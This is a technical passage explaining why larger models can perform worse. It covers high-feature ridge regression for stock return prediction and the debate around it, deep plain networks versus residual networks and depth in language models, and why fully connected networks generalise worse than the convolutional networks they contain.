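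$$\text{EDF}=1+\sum_j\frac{e_j}{e_j+z},$$

where $z$ is the penalty and the $e_j$ are the variances of the centred features along their principal directions in the training sample. Twelve centred months span at most 11 directions, so the total can't exceed 12, however many features there are. *Implicit Regularization of Random Feature Models* (2020) gives a similar limit for random features in general, with an effective dimension no larger than the number of examples or the number of features, whichever is smaller.

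Guo and colleagues scale every feature to a variance of about 1, so the 11 directions share a total variance of roughly 11,000. If they shared it equally, each $e_j$ would be 1,000, and a penalty of 1,000 would leave 6.5 effective degrees of freedom. The median cross-validated penalty, about 4,600, would leave 3.0. Unequal variances lower this number, and Guo and colleagues report a median of 2.49. In a typical month, then, the average accounts for one degree of freedom and all 15 inputs together account for about one and a half.

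This count uses the training months. An interpolating regression always has the full 12, even if its forecasts for new months barely differ from the average. The noise measure in the previous section, which uses new inputs, keeps falling as features are added.

### Nagel's momentum explanation

Nagel studies the original version without an intercept and explains more of its profit than the historical average does. Let $Z$ hold the training features, one row per month, and let $z_t$ hold the current ones. The minimum-norm forecast is

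$$\hat R_{t+1}=w^\top r,\qquad w^\top=z_t^\top Z^\top(ZZ^\top)^{-1},$$

where $r$ contains the 12 training returns. The weights $w$ depend only on the inputs. Months that resemble the current one get more weight.

This method is sensible with a long history, because it can find months, perhaps decades ago, when an input such as the dividend–price ratio was near its present value, and average the returns that followed. But in a 12-month window, the most similar month is usually the latest. If one input drifts by 0.1 units a month, the kernel formula gives the current month a similarity of 0.98 to last month, 0.49 to six months ago and 0.06 to a year ago. If the input drifts twice as fast, these fall to 0.92, 0.06 and practically zero. The full formula also adjusts for similarities among the training months, but Nagel finds the same pattern in the actual weights, which are largest for the latest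 return and smaller overall when the inputs are volatile.

The result is close to a *momentum* strategy, which invests more after the market has risen. Nagel imitates it with a weighted sum of the last 12 returns, with weights proportional to 12 for the latest month, 11 for the month before, and so on down to 1. Nagel then divides the sum by the average variance of the 15 inputs over those months, so the strategy takes smaller positions when the inputs are volatile. Controlling for this strategy as well as the market reduces the alpha of the 12,000-feature model by about two thirds and lowers its $t$-statistic from 2.417 to 0.945.

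Two experiments test whether the regression finds this pattern in the returns or imposes it. Nagel first added an artificial component to the returns so that falls tended to follow rises. The model still put positive weights on recent returns, and its market-adjusted returns were negative. Nagel then scrambled the inputs to remove most of their predictive content while keeping their persistence and changing volatility. The abnormal returns hardly changed. These results are strong evidence that the short-window profits came from a weighting scheme that happened to suit the historical data. Almost all of those profits came before the 1970s.

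### The reply from Kelly and Malamud

Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, write that the challenges to the original study "ultimately have little bearing on the theoretical arguments or empirical findings." They distinguish *nominal complexity*, the number of features divided by the number of training examples, from *effective complexity*. Kilic (2025), in *Virtue or Mirage?*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, explains effective complexity as the number of parameters the model effectively uses, after explicit and implicit shrinkage, divided by the sample size. According to Kilic, Kelly and Malamud maintain that nominal complexity drives performance in stock markets. On this view, showing that a model has few effective parameters is no objection to giving it thousands of features.

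This is consistent with the earlier regression examples, where an interpolating model on 1,000 features was about as sensitive to noise as least squares on two or three but had a lower test error. However, the distinction does not show that the stock market model beats the average. Guo and colleagues' $R^2$ measures that directly, however complexity is defined.

Kelly and Malamud also defend leaving out the intercept. According to lecture slides titled *Virtue of Complexity* (2025), they did so to keep the model from picking up the momentum effect. An intercept fitted to 12 months is a momentum forecast, but Nagel's weights show that omitting it did not keep momentum out. Kelly and Malamud also object that Nagel constructed his benchmark after the fact from their own results. That is a fair reason to question whether an investor in 1950 would have used it, but it doesn't affect the evidence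 from the altered returns. Guo and colleagues avoid the objection by using the historical average, which long predates the dispute.

Another critic, Buncic, averaged the forecasts over many random draws before measuring performance, and found that the advantage of large models disappeared once the regression also had an intercept. According to Nagel, Kelly and Malamud reply that averaging many small models produces a large one. They are right, because the average is a linear function of all the small models' features, so this comparison isn't a clean test of small models.

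Kelly works at both Yale and AQR Capital Management, an investment firm. Malamud consults for the firm, according to the author note in Didisheim, Ke and colleagues (2025), *Complexity for the Pricing Kernel*. The firm's website presents the reply as a defence of "our prior research". Readers don't have to take the main figures on trust, though, because Nagel used the original replication data and reproduced the published statistics exactly before changing anything.

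### How much signal is enough

Unpenalised regression beats a zero forecast only if the signal-to-noise ratio exceeds the threshold from the previous section, $p/(p-n-1)$ for $p$ independent features of equal variance and $n$ examples. For 12,000 features and 12 months, the threshold is 1.001, so the inputs would have to explain more than half of the variation in returns. Laguerre (2026), in *Is sophistication a panacea?*, notes that the $R^2$ in return prediction rarely exceeds 5%.

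A ridge penalty $\lambda$ lowers the threshold. When $p$ is much larger than $n$, the penalty multiplies the forecast by about $a=p/(p+\lambda)$, and the condition becomes

$$\frac{s}{\sigma^2}>\frac{a}{2-a},$$

where $s$ is the signal variance. If the inputs could explain 5% of the variation, the penalty would have to shrink the forecasts by at least 90%. Even the best penalty, which shrinks them by 95%, would give an $R^2$ of only about 0.0000025, because 12 examples reveal almost nothing about 12,000 independent directions. Any real gain must therefore come from features that overlap heavily and a signal that lies mostly in the directions they share. Kilic reports that Kelly and Malamud also make success depend on the strength and structure of the signal among the features, properties they call concentration and alignment.

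Laguerre derives a threshold of this kind for ridge regression on random features that need not be independent. Below a certain penalty, the regression can't beat a zero forecast, however strong the signal. Above it, whether the regression beats the zero forecast depends on the penalty and the signal-to-noise ratio, and a weaker signal requires a heavier penalty. Laguerre used the theory to set a minimum penalty for predicting stock returns, and the resulting portfolios earned substantially more than a short-term reversal strategy, which bets against recent price moves. This is the most favourable recent evidence for random features in this setting. But the benchmark is the zero forecast, which Laguerre equates with the reversal strategy, so the result doesn't conflict with the failure to beat the historical average.

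Kilic applied the method to eight exchange rates with 12,000 features. The forecasts beat a random walk, which predicts no change, for three currencies with one set of inputs and for one currency with another set. The average $R^2$ across all eight was negative for every penalty and training window. With ten-year windows, a portfolio based on the forecasts had a Sharpe ratio close to 0.40, but its returns became statistically insignificant once the regression included an intercept. Without an intercept, the slopes had captured each currency's average drift, as they had the stock market's average return.

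### When the relation changes

All these thresholds assume that the inputs predict returns in the same way during training and testing. In markets, the relation can change, which statisticians call *posterior drift*. Coqueret and Laguerre (2026), in *Overparametrized models with posterior drift*, extend the minimum-norm formula to this case. Let $\beta$ be the true coefficients during training and $\beta'$ those at test time. With more features than examples, drift adds about $\frac np\lVert\beta'-\beta\rVert^2$ to the test error. In large samples, beating a zero forecast then requires

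$$\lVert\beta'\rVert^2-\lVert\beta'-\beta\rVert^2>\sigma^2\,\frac{p}{p-n}.$$

The change in the coefficients directly offsets the signal. If it is as large as the new coefficients, the regression can't beat the simpler predictor even without noise. Laguerre shows that drift also raises the threshold for random features with a penalty. When the signal is weaker at test time than in training, the mismatch distorts the model's relative error more as the number of features grows.

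Coqueret and Laguerre also reran the original strategy over separate 15-year periods. Its average monthly return was 0.5% in 1975–1989 and 7% in 2005–2019, compared with 4% over the whole sample. These are raw returns, without Nagel's adjustment for the market. A good average over 90 years is therefore a poor guide to what an investor would have earned in any one 15-year period.

### Longer histories

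Returns may be predictable even when a model fails to beat the average. Lazarus (2022), in a discussion of *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, points out that they may follow a pattern too high-dimensional or too changeable to learn from the available data. *Limits To (Machine) Learning* (2025) uses random-feature regressions to estimate a lower bound on the true predictability, which can be higher than the measured fit. This bound may matter to economists studying how markets work, but an investor still needs a forecast that does better on new data.

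Kilic cites a calculation by Fallahgoul that, under the original study's parameter values, no method can reduce prediction error with less than about 340 months of data. More data helped the coin-flippers, but it did not reliably give this model a significant alpha. With ten-year windows and a light penalty, Guo and colleagues found an alpha that was significant at the 5% level after controlling for the average, but it was not significant in either half of the sample or when cross-validation chose the penalty. They also trained the model on all data since 1930 and tested it from 1975 to 2020, and its alpha was insignificant even with at least 45 years of history.

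## Deeper networks that fit even the training data worse

In the regression examples, a formula gives the least-squares solution, so the optimisation error is zero. Neural networks have no such formula. Training starts from random weights and changes them in many small steps, and it can end far from the best weights. In 2015, researchers studying image recognition found that adding layers to a network could raise its training error, even though the deeper network could express everything the shallower one could.

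### The identity-layer construction

A layer of a plain network computes $\phi(Wx)$, where $x$ is the previous layer's output, $W$ is a weight matrix and $\phi$ is a fixed nonlinear function. Image networks commonly use the rectified linear unit (ReLU) for $\phi$, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He et al., 2015) describes a deeper network made by copying the layers of a trained shallow network and inserting extra layers that pass on their input unchanged. Both networks compute the same function, so they have the same training error.

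With ReLU, an inserted layer passes on its input unchanged if $W$ is the identity matrix. The input comes from an earlier ReLU and has no negative entries, so a second ReLU changes nothing. Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens (2015), in *Net2Net*, point out that this doesn't work for some other activation functions, such as the logistic sigmoid. With *batch normalisation*, which standardises each unit's values over a batch of examples, the inserted layer also needs a scale and an offset that undo the standardisation.

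Kaiming He and colleagues trained plain networks with 20, 32, 44 and 56 layers on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images. Training error rose with depth, and the 56-layer network also had a higher test error than the 20-layer one. A 110-layer network had an error above 60%. They found the same pattern on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. A 34-layer network had a higher training error than an 18-layer one throughout training, and its validation error was 28.54%, compared with 27.94% for the 18-layer network.

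Overfitting can't explain the higher training error. Suppose training gives the shallow network a training error of $a$ and the deep one a higher error, $b$. Copying the shallow network's layers into the deep one and setting the extra layers to the identity gives a training error of $a$, so the deep network's lowest possible training error is at most $a$. Training therefore missed that minimum by at least $b-a$, regardless of test error.

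It is less clear why training misses this solution. Kaiming He and colleagues checked that the gradients, which determine each training step, had not shrunk towards zero in the plain networks. Training three times as long didn't solve the problem. They conjectured that very deep plain networks converge exponentially slowly, but did not identify the cause.

### How a residual connection helps

Their remedy was the *residual connection*, which adds a block's input to its output. A block of two layers computes

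$$y=x+F(x),\qquad F(x)=W_2\,\phi(W_1x+b_1)+b_2,$$

and then applies another ReLU. If all the weights and offsets are zero, then $F(x)=0$ and $y=x$, as *Primal-dual residual networks* (2018) spells out. A plain layer must learn a matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere to pass on its input, whereas a residual block only has to keep its weights near zero. Leaving batch normalisation aside, the usual penalty on squared weights pulls a residual block towards the identity, but it pulls a plain layer towards an output of zero.

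Residual connections also give the training signal a direct path. He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, show this by ignoring the final ReLU and adding up the blocks from $l$ to $L-1$:

$$x_L=x_l+\sum_{i=l}^{L-1}F_i(x_i),\qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal E}{\partial x_l}=\frac{\partial \mathcal E}{\partial x_L}\Bigl(1+\frac{\partial}{\partial x_l}\sum_{i=l}^{L-1}F_i(x_i)\Bigr),$$

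where $\mathcal E$ is the loss. The 1 in the second formula carries the gradient from late blocks to early ones at full strength. In a test, they multiplied every shortcut in a 110-layer network by 0.5. Over its 54 blocks, this reduces the 1 to $0.5^{54}$, or about $6\times10^{-17}$. Training failed, or, if they halved $F$ too, ended with a test error of 12.35% instead of 6.61%. The direct path may not be the whole explanation, though, since the gradients in the plain networks had healthy sizes as well.

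On ImageNet, residual connections reversed the effect of depth. The table gives the validation errors:

| | Plain | Residual |
|---|---|---|
| 18 layers | 27.94% | 27.88% |
| 34 layers | 28.54% | 25.03% |

The 34-layer residual network also had a much lower training error than the 18-layer one. These residual connections have no parameters, so the networks in each row are the same size. The containment argument applies to networks in the same column, but not to a plain network and a residual one, because neither class need contain the other. With three-layer blocks, the validation error of residual networks continued to fall with depth, from 22.85% at 50 layers to 21.75% at 101 and 21.43% at 152.

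Residual connections don't always eliminate the problem. *Identity Connections in Residual Nets Improve Noise Stability* (2019) reports training losses for simplified networks after a fixed number of passes through the data. Going from 32 to 44 layers raised the loss from 0.13 to 0.46 without residual connections and from 0.055 to 0.083 with them.

Networks with learned shortcuts are another case of a larger class that trains worse. In their 2016 paper, He and colleagues replaced each fixed shortcut in the 110-layer network with a learned linear map. These maps could have learned the identity, but the training error rose, and the test error went from 6.61% to 12.22%. The researchers also tried multiplying each shortcut by a learned gate. The test error was 12.86% when the gates started at 0.5 and 6.91% when they started at about 0.998. The two gated versions have the same hypothesis class,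 so the difference comes from the starting point.

### When both networks fit the training data

He and colleagues also trained a residual network with 1,202 layers on CIFAR-10. Its training error was below 0.1%, similar to that of the 110-layer network, but its test error was 7.93%, against an average of 6.61% over five runs of the 110-layer network. Here training did find a predictor that fits the data, but one that generalizes worse, so the extra test error is estimation error in the error decomposition. He and colleagues attribute it to overfitting, because the larger network had 19.4 million parameters for 50,000 images, compared with 1.7 million for the smaller one.

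However, test error doesn't depend only on the number of parameters. In 2016, He and colleagues moved the normalisation and the ReLU to the start of each block, so that nothing altered the sum passing along the shortcuts. Going from 164 to 1,001 layers raised the test error from 5.93% to 7.61% with the original blocks, but lowered it from 5.46% to 4.92% with the new ones. They attribute the improvement to easier optimisation and a regularising effect of batch normalisation.

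### Starting from a copy

Chen and colleagues turned the identity-layer construction into a training method. They start the larger network from a trained smaller one instead of from random weights. To make the network deeper, they insert identity layers. To make it wider, they duplicate units and divide the outgoing weights among the copies. For example, a unit with an outgoing weight of 0.8 becomes two units with outgoing weights of 0.4. Exact copies would receive the same updates and stay identical, so the method adds a little noise unless training already includes randomness that separates them.

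Apart from this noise, the larger network starts with the smaller one's training error. Further training could raise that error, but if the version with the lowest training error is saved, it will fit the training data at least as well as the smaller network did, though its test error may be higher.

Chen and colleagues trained a slim version of an ImageNet network, with about 30% of the usual parameters in most layers, and then widened it to full size. The widened network reached its final accuracy after about 3 million batches, while a full-size network trained from random weights took about 5 million to reach the same accuracy. Starting from the slim network shortened training but didn't improve the final accuracy, presumably because ordinary training already worked well at that size.

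Later methods apply the idea to transformers, the networks used in current language models. Some keep the smaller network's function exactly, but copying existing layers into the middle of a network generally doesn't, so the larger network may start with a higher training error. Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025), in *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, tested this kind of growth on a model with 1.7 billion parameters. Training was 1.29 times as fast as training at full depth from the start. The better of two variants had the same loss on held-out text as the full-depth model, 1.96, and scored 18.59% on mathematical word problems, compared with the full-depth model's 13.75%.

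### Depth in current language models

Transformers have residual connections, so the failure of plain networks is mostly history. Current research on depth asks how much the later layers contribute. In the most common design, a block computes

$$x_{l+1}=x_l+f(\mathrm{LN}(x_l)),$$

where LN, *layer normalisation*, rescales its input to a standard size. Each block adds to a running sum, which grows with depth. Normalisation divides by the size of that sum, so a given change in $x_l$ has less effect on $f$ in later blocks. The derivative of a late block is therefore close to the identity matrix.

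*The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2025) argues that many late layers do little because they stay too close to the identity. The researchers removed one layer at a time from models such as Qwen3 and LLaMA2, and found that removing many of those after the 18th caused little loss on a test of general knowledge. This is nearly the opposite of the problem in plain networks, where training couldn't find the identity. The deeper model need not be worse, but it wastes computation. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) also finds less effective and more redundant layers in deeper models. According to *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025), the fraction of layers that models use effectively stays roughly constant as the models get larger.

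Sun and colleagues propose multiplying the normalised input of layer $l$ by $1/\sqrt l$. The next weight matrix could absorb this constant, so the hypothesis class is unchanged and only the learning rule differs. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the change lowered the final training loss from 2.69 to 2.50. The class therefore contained a predictor with lower training loss than the one standard training found.

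Other evidence on this method is mixed. Kapl and colleagues found no improvement in held-out loss at 1.7 billion parameters, and the late layers contributed less than in the standard model. *LayerRoPE* (Srivastava and Kanan, 2026) found that the method beat the standard design on most tasks at 1.3 billion parameters. But in very narrow networks with 48 to 512 layers, its loss got worse beyond 96 layers, even with the learning rate tuned at each depth.

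The standard design also got worse in that experiment, between 256 and 512 layers. This is weaker evidence because it comes from one run at a learning rate shared by all methods, and Srivastava and Kanan don't list the standard design among those that still broke down after tuning. Their own method scales each block's input and output according to the block's depth, and its loss kept falling almost steadily up to 512 layers. The method makes the running sum larger, whereas Sun and colleagues try to restrain it, so growth of the sum may not be harmful in itself. Two other designs also benefit from extreme depth. *SpanNorm* (2026) reports a training loss that falls steadily up to 512 layers, and *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) reports better results than the standard design at every depth from 64 to 1,024 layers.

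Changing the shortcuts can still cause problems at large scale. *Hyper-connections* replace the single running sum with several parallel ones, called streams, and mix them at each layer with a learned matrix. This class contains the ordinary residual network, because the streams remain identical if they start as copies, the mixing matrix is the identity, and every block reads their average and adds its output to all of them.

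In *mHC*, a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained such a model with 27 billion parameters and four streams. The loss jumped at around step 12,000, and the combined mixing matrices amplified signals up to about 3,000 times. A gain of only 14% per layer would amplify a signal about 2,600 times over 60 layers.

Xie and colleagues therefore require the mixing matrices to be *doubly stochastic*, meaning that their entries are non-negative and every row and column sums to 1. Each new stream is then a weighted average of the old ones. A product of such matrices is also doubly stochastic, so amplification can't build up with depth. Averaging identical streams leaves them unchanged, so the constrained class still contains the ordinary network. The largest gain fell to about 1.6, which exceeds 1 because the method enforces the constraint only approximately.

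The constrained model's final training loss was 0.021 below the ordinary network's. It also beat the unconstrained model on seven of eight benchmarks, although the constraint rules out many mixing matrices. The unconstrained model still beat the ordinary network on all eight, so its instability didn't cancel the benefit of the extra streams. DeepSeek has since used the constrained version in its V4 models, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

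### Comparing training errors first

When a larger network has a higher test error than a smaller one it contains, the first thing to check is the training error. Both networks should be evaluated on the same training examples, with random input distortions switched off. If the larger network's training error is higher, training has missed a better solution that is known to exist, and it may help to change the learning rate, normalisation, shortcut connections or initial weights. If its training error is equal or lower, training has found a predictor that fits the training examples at least as well but generalises worse, and more data or different regularisation is more likely to help.

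On ImageNet, Kaiming He and colleagues compared their original 200-layer network with a 152-layer network that had 16 fewer blocks but was otherwise the same. The deeper network had a higher validation error (21.8% against 21.3%) but a lower training error, so they diagnosed overfitting. With a new block design, which they credit with a regularising effect, the 200-layer network's validation error fell to 20.7%, below the 21.1% of a 152-layer network with the same design.

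A higher training error is not always worth removing. At 164 layers on CIFAR-10, the new blocks ended with a slightly higher training loss than the original ones but a lower test error. The comparison also needs care with language models that are trained on each text only once. Their training loss is measured on text the model has not yet learned from, so it behaves like a test loss. To measure how well the finished model fits its training text, one has to run it on that text again. "Larger language models trained on a fixed text" covers models that are trained on the same text many times.

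## Fully connected networks that contain convolutional ones

In a *fully connected* layer, each output is a weighted sum of all the inputs, with a separate weight for each input-output pair. A *convolutional* layer slides one small set of weights, called a *filter*, across an image. A wide enough fully connected network can compute everything a convolutional network can, and both can fit the training images, but the fully connected one usually has a higher test error.

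### A convolution as a matrix

Take an image two pixels high and three pixels wide, with the pixels numbered row by row from $x_1$ to $x_6$. A two-by-two filter with top row $(p,q)$ and bottom row $(r,s)$ fits into it in two positions. Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann (2023), in *Scaling MLPs*, write such a convolution as a matrix product, which here is

$$\begin{pmatrix} p & q & 0 & r & s & 0\\ 0 & p & q & 0 & r & s\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}x_1\\ \vdots\\ x_6\end{pmatrix}.$$

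A fully connected layer of the same shape has 12 free weights. The convolution sets four of them to zero, so each output depends only on its own patch of the image (*locality*). It also makes the other eight equal in pairs (*weight sharing*), which leaves four free weights. With $(p,q,r,s)=(-1,1,-1,1)$, an image whose rows are both $(0,0,1)$ gives the outputs $(0,2)$. If the edge moves one pixel to the left, so that both rows are $(0,1,1)$, the response moves with it and the outputs are $(2,0)$.

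Keeping the zeros but not the equalities gives a *locally connected* layer with eight free weights. As *Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch* (2020) notes, fully connected networks contain the corresponding locally connected ones, which in turn contain the convolutional ones. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, a convolutional layer with 64 three-by-three filters has 1,728 weights, while a fully connected layer with the same inputs and outputs has about 201 million.

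d'Ascoli, Sagun and colleagues (2019), in *Finding the Needle in the Haystack with Convolutions*, compared two networks with exactly this relation on CIFAR-10. The convolutional network classified about 72% of test images correctly. The fully connected network that contains it reached only 55% to 57.5%, depending on which of their two figures one takes.

### A task where the gap is provable

The usual explanation is that convolutional networks have a better inductive bias. Li, Zhang and Arora (2020), in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, point out that nobody had proved this, and that it is hard to prove because fully connected networks contain convolutional ones. Training could in principle set a fully connected network's unneeded weights to zero and make the others equal wherever a convolutional network shares weights. A proof therefore has to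 show that the usual learning rules don't do this.

Their simplest example has inputs with $d$ coordinates, all zero except one, which is 1 or −1. The label is the sign of that coordinate. A convolutional network with a one-pixel filter of weight $w$, followed by a sum over all positions, outputs $w$ times the label. One training example is enough to learn the sign of $w$.

Suppose we train a fully connected network by gradient descent from random Gaussian weights, and test it on an input whose only nonzero coordinate, say the seventh, was zero in every training example. Flipping the sign of the seventh coordinate changes neither the training data nor the distribution of the starting weights, and gradient descent on the flipped problem mirrors gradient descent on the original. The network is therefore just as likely to output "positive" when the seventh coordinate is −1 as when it is 1, so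 it is wrong half the time on such inputs. With 1,000 coordinates and 500 training examples, 61% of test inputs have a nonzero coordinate that was zero in every training example, so the expected error is at least 30%.

The general property behind this argument is *orthogonal equivariance*. If we rotate or reflect all inputs in the same way, training and test inputs alike, the distribution of the predictions stays the same. Let $R$ be the rotation and $W_1$ the first layer's weight matrix. Since

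$$W_1x=(W_1R^{-1})(Rx),$$

a network with first-layer weights $W_1R^{-1}$ computes the same function of the rotated inputs. A gradient step on the rotated problem is the rotated version of the original step, and Gaussian starting weights have the same distribution after a rotation. Li and colleagues show that the property holds for a fully connected network of any depth and width. Momentum and a penalty on the squared weights don't break it.

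The main theorem of "Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?" uses inputs with $2d$ independent standard Gaussian coordinates. The label records whether the sum of squares is larger for the first $d$ coordinates than for the last $d$. Any orthogonally equivariant learning rule needs on the order of $d^2$ examples to bring the error below a certain constant. A two-layer convolutional network reaches any given error with a number of examples that doesn't depend on $d$, because it squares the coordinates, adds up each half, and has to learn little more than a weight for each half and an offset.

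The proof of the lower bound has three steps:

1. Rotating the inputs turns the task into another one. Gaussian inputs have the same distribution after a rotation, so the two tasks differ only in how the labels depend on the inputs. An equivariant rule has the same expected error on both. If it can learn the original task from $n$ examples, it can learn every rotated version from $n$ examples.
2. There are very many rotated versions. A rotation mixes the coordinates, so the label comes to depend on products of different coordinates, and there are on the order of $d^2$ such products. Li and colleagues find at least $(C/\varepsilon)^{d(d-1)/2}$ versions, for some constant $C$, any two of which disagree on at least a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs.
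3. The inputs carry no information about which version is the true one. Only the labels do, and each provides at most one bit. Picking out one of $N$ versions takes about $\log_2 N$ bits, which here is of order $d^2$.

This argument does not depend on the size of the hypothesis class. With the same fully connected class, a learning rule that considered only convolutional weights would need only a constant number of examples. Li and colleagues give a single task that is hard for every equivariant learning rule. A proof based on the VC dimension would have been weaker, because it shows only that each rule has some hard task, and a task that is hard with one learning-rate schedule might be easy with another.

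They give explicit numbers for a regression version, in which the answer is a weighted sum of the $d$ squared coordinates with unknown weights. With $d=100$, an equivariant rule needs at least 4,634 examples to guarantee an expected squared error of 10% of the answer's mean square for any weights, while a convolutional network needs at most 100.

Some popular optimisers, such as Adam, adjust the step size separately for each weight, so a rotation changes their result but renumbering the pixels doesn't. To study such rules, Li and colleagues use images of $d$ pixels in a row, all black except for two white pixels that are either adjacent or separated by one black pixel. A rule that ignores the order of the pixels needs at least $d/10$ examples to tell the two cases apart with an expected error of 25%. A convolutional network learns to tell them apart perfectly from nine examples with 99% probability.

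These tasks suit the convolutional networks unusually well, because squaring and pooling compute exactly the sums that determine the label in the main theorem. Li and colleagues also trained more ordinary networks on CIFAR-10 images, labelled by which of two colour channels had the larger sum of squares. The convolutional networks consistently did better, even against fully connected ones with 10,000 units per hidden layer, but this label is artificial too. The theorem proves that the learning rule's symmetry can cause a very large gap, but it doesn't show how much of the gap in ordinary image recognition, such as recognising cats and ships, is due to that symmetry.

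### Locality and weight sharing separately

Locally connected networks make it possible to study locality and weight sharing separately. Mori and Weber (2026), in *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks*, analyse a problem in which a convolutional network generates the answers. The inputs have $P$ positions with many features each, and every training step uses a new example. If the positions are uncorrelated, a locally connected network follows exactly the same learning curve as a convolutional one but needs $P$ times as many examples to reach each point on it, because a shared filter learns from all $P$ positions in each example while a separate filter learns from only one. Locality has a smaller effect here, since using filters larger than necessary makes the number of examples needed grow like $D\log D$ instead of $D$, where $D$ is the number of features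 per position.

Strong correlation between positions, as in natural images, can reverse the ranking. With noisy labels and the same small learning rate for both networks, the locally connected one ends with lower error. If each network uses the best learning rate for the length of training, the locally connected one has lower error after short training and the convolutional one has lower error after long training. The larger class can therefore have lower test error even though the smaller class contains the true answer and has fewer weights to learn.

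*Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (2025) also finds that weight sharing matters most later in training on artificial data with a hierarchical structure. Locally connected networks kept up with convolutional ones at first but then needed many more steps. *Does Sparse Connectivity Improve Generalization?* (2026) instead attributes the benefit to locality, and its analysis of how gradient descent regularises convolutional networks also covers networks without weight sharing. The two results are compatible because the first concerns training speed and the second a limit on overfitting.

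### Starting from a convolutional network

The theorem of Li and colleagues requires starting weights that have no preferred direction. d'Ascoli and colleagues tested what happens without this condition. They trained a network with three convolutional layers on CIFAR-10 for 150 passes through the data and saved copies along the way. They then rewrote each copy as a fully connected network that computes the same function, using matrices like the one above, and trained it for another 100 passes with every weight free to change.

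The results depended on when they lifted the constraints:

| Start of fully connected training | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary random weights | about 57.5% |
| Untrained convolutional network | about 62.5% |
| Convolutional network after about 20 passes | above 72% |
| Fully trained convolutional network | about 72% |

All four rows have the same hypothesis class, so the starting point accounts for the differences. Even an untrained convolutional network is a better start than ordinary random weights. Lifting the constraints after about 20 passes gave higher accuracy than keeping them to the end. d'Ascoli and colleagues conclude that the convolutional constraints help mainly early in training. The comparison with the convolutional network isn't fully controlled, because they used a learning rate of 0.1 before lifting the constraints and 0.01 after. They acknowledge that it is unclear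 which rate is fair, and report similar results with Adam, which adapts its step sizes.

The networks also stayed close to where they started. d'Ascoli and colleagues measured the norm of the weights that locality would have set to zero, as a share of the norm of all weights. This share never exceeded 8% in the networks that started as convolutional ones, compared with about 97% in the ordinary fully connected network. These extra weights came to resemble faint silhouettes of objects. They were useless on their own but improved accuracy when combined with the convolutional part. Gradient descent thus found good predictors outside the convolutional class, but only when it started from a convolutional network.

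### How more data changes the comparison

If the larger class mainly needs more examples, its disadvantage should shrink as the training set grows. The best-known evidence comes from the *vision transformer*, which cuts an image into patches and uses *attention* to combine information from all of them, however far apart. Apart from the patches, it has very little built-in information about which parts of an image are neighbours. It is less constrained than a convolutional network, though neither network's hypothesis class necessarily contains the other's.

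Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, trained vision transformers on three sets of labelled images and then fine-tuned them on ImageNet. With only ImageNet's 1.3 million images, the transformers were a few percentage points less accurate than residual networks of similar size, and the larger transformer, with 307 million parameters, did worse than the one with 86 million. With 14 million images the two transformers were about equal, and with 303 million the larger one was clearly better. It then reached 87.76% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 87.54% for a large convolutional network trained on the same images, and used about a fifteenth of the computation. They concluded that large-scale training mattered more than the assumptions about images built into convolutional networks.

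Later work weakened that conclusion. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) updated the design of a convolutional network step by step until it matched the transformers of the time. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023), Smith, Brock and colleagues trained convolutional networks on about four billion labelled images. The networks matched the reported results of vision transformers with similar computing budgets, and the best reached 90.4% accuracy on ImageNet. More data had helped transformers catch up with convolutional networks but had not given them a lasting advantage.

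Fully connected networks, also called multilayer perceptrons or MLPs, are a harder test because they don't even use patches. Bachmann and colleagues trained one with six blocks, with and without *data augmentation*, which here means randomly flipping, cropping and blending the training images. They also pre-trained it on about 12 million images from a larger version of ImageNet. The table gives test accuracies, with an 18-layer residual network for comparison:

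| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, no augmentation | 58.1% | 30.5% | 8.7% |
| MLP, augmentation | 75.4% | 50.4% | 31.7% |
| MLP, pre-trained without augmentation | 69.9% | 43.0% | 15.2% |
| MLP, pre-trained with augmentation | 91.5% | 76.4% | 38.7% |
| Residual network, no pre-training | 93.2% | 75.6% | 69.7% |

Pre-training brought the MLP's accuracy close to the residual network's on the two small data sets, but the residual network needed only their 50,000 training images. On ImageNet the MLP remained far behind, though it was also given smaller versions of the images. Augmentation mattered more than the extra images did. It also breaks the symmetry in the theorem of Li and colleagues, because cropping depends on the positions of pixels. Training on randomly cropped images leads the network to classify a shifted cat as a cat, an ability largely built into convolutional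 networks.

Research from 2025 and 2026 has not settled on one design. According to *Beyond MACs* (2026), many current image networks combine convolution, attention and small fully connected blocks, and earlier experiments suggest that attention adds capacity while convolution improves generalisation. *Attentive Convolution* (2025) reports that a purely convolutional design is more accurate and efficient than leading forms of attention and hybrids. *Interpolation between Convolution and Attention via K-Nearest Neighbors* (2026) finds that a design between the two improves on both at ImageNet scale. In the same paper, restricting which parts of the image the attention version could combine helped on small data sets but hurt on ImageNet. *DINOv3* (2025) describes a large model trained without labels. According to *UltraBench 2* (2026), it has 7 billion parameters and learned from 1.689 billion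 images. Its developers used it to train smaller models, both transformers and convolutional networks.

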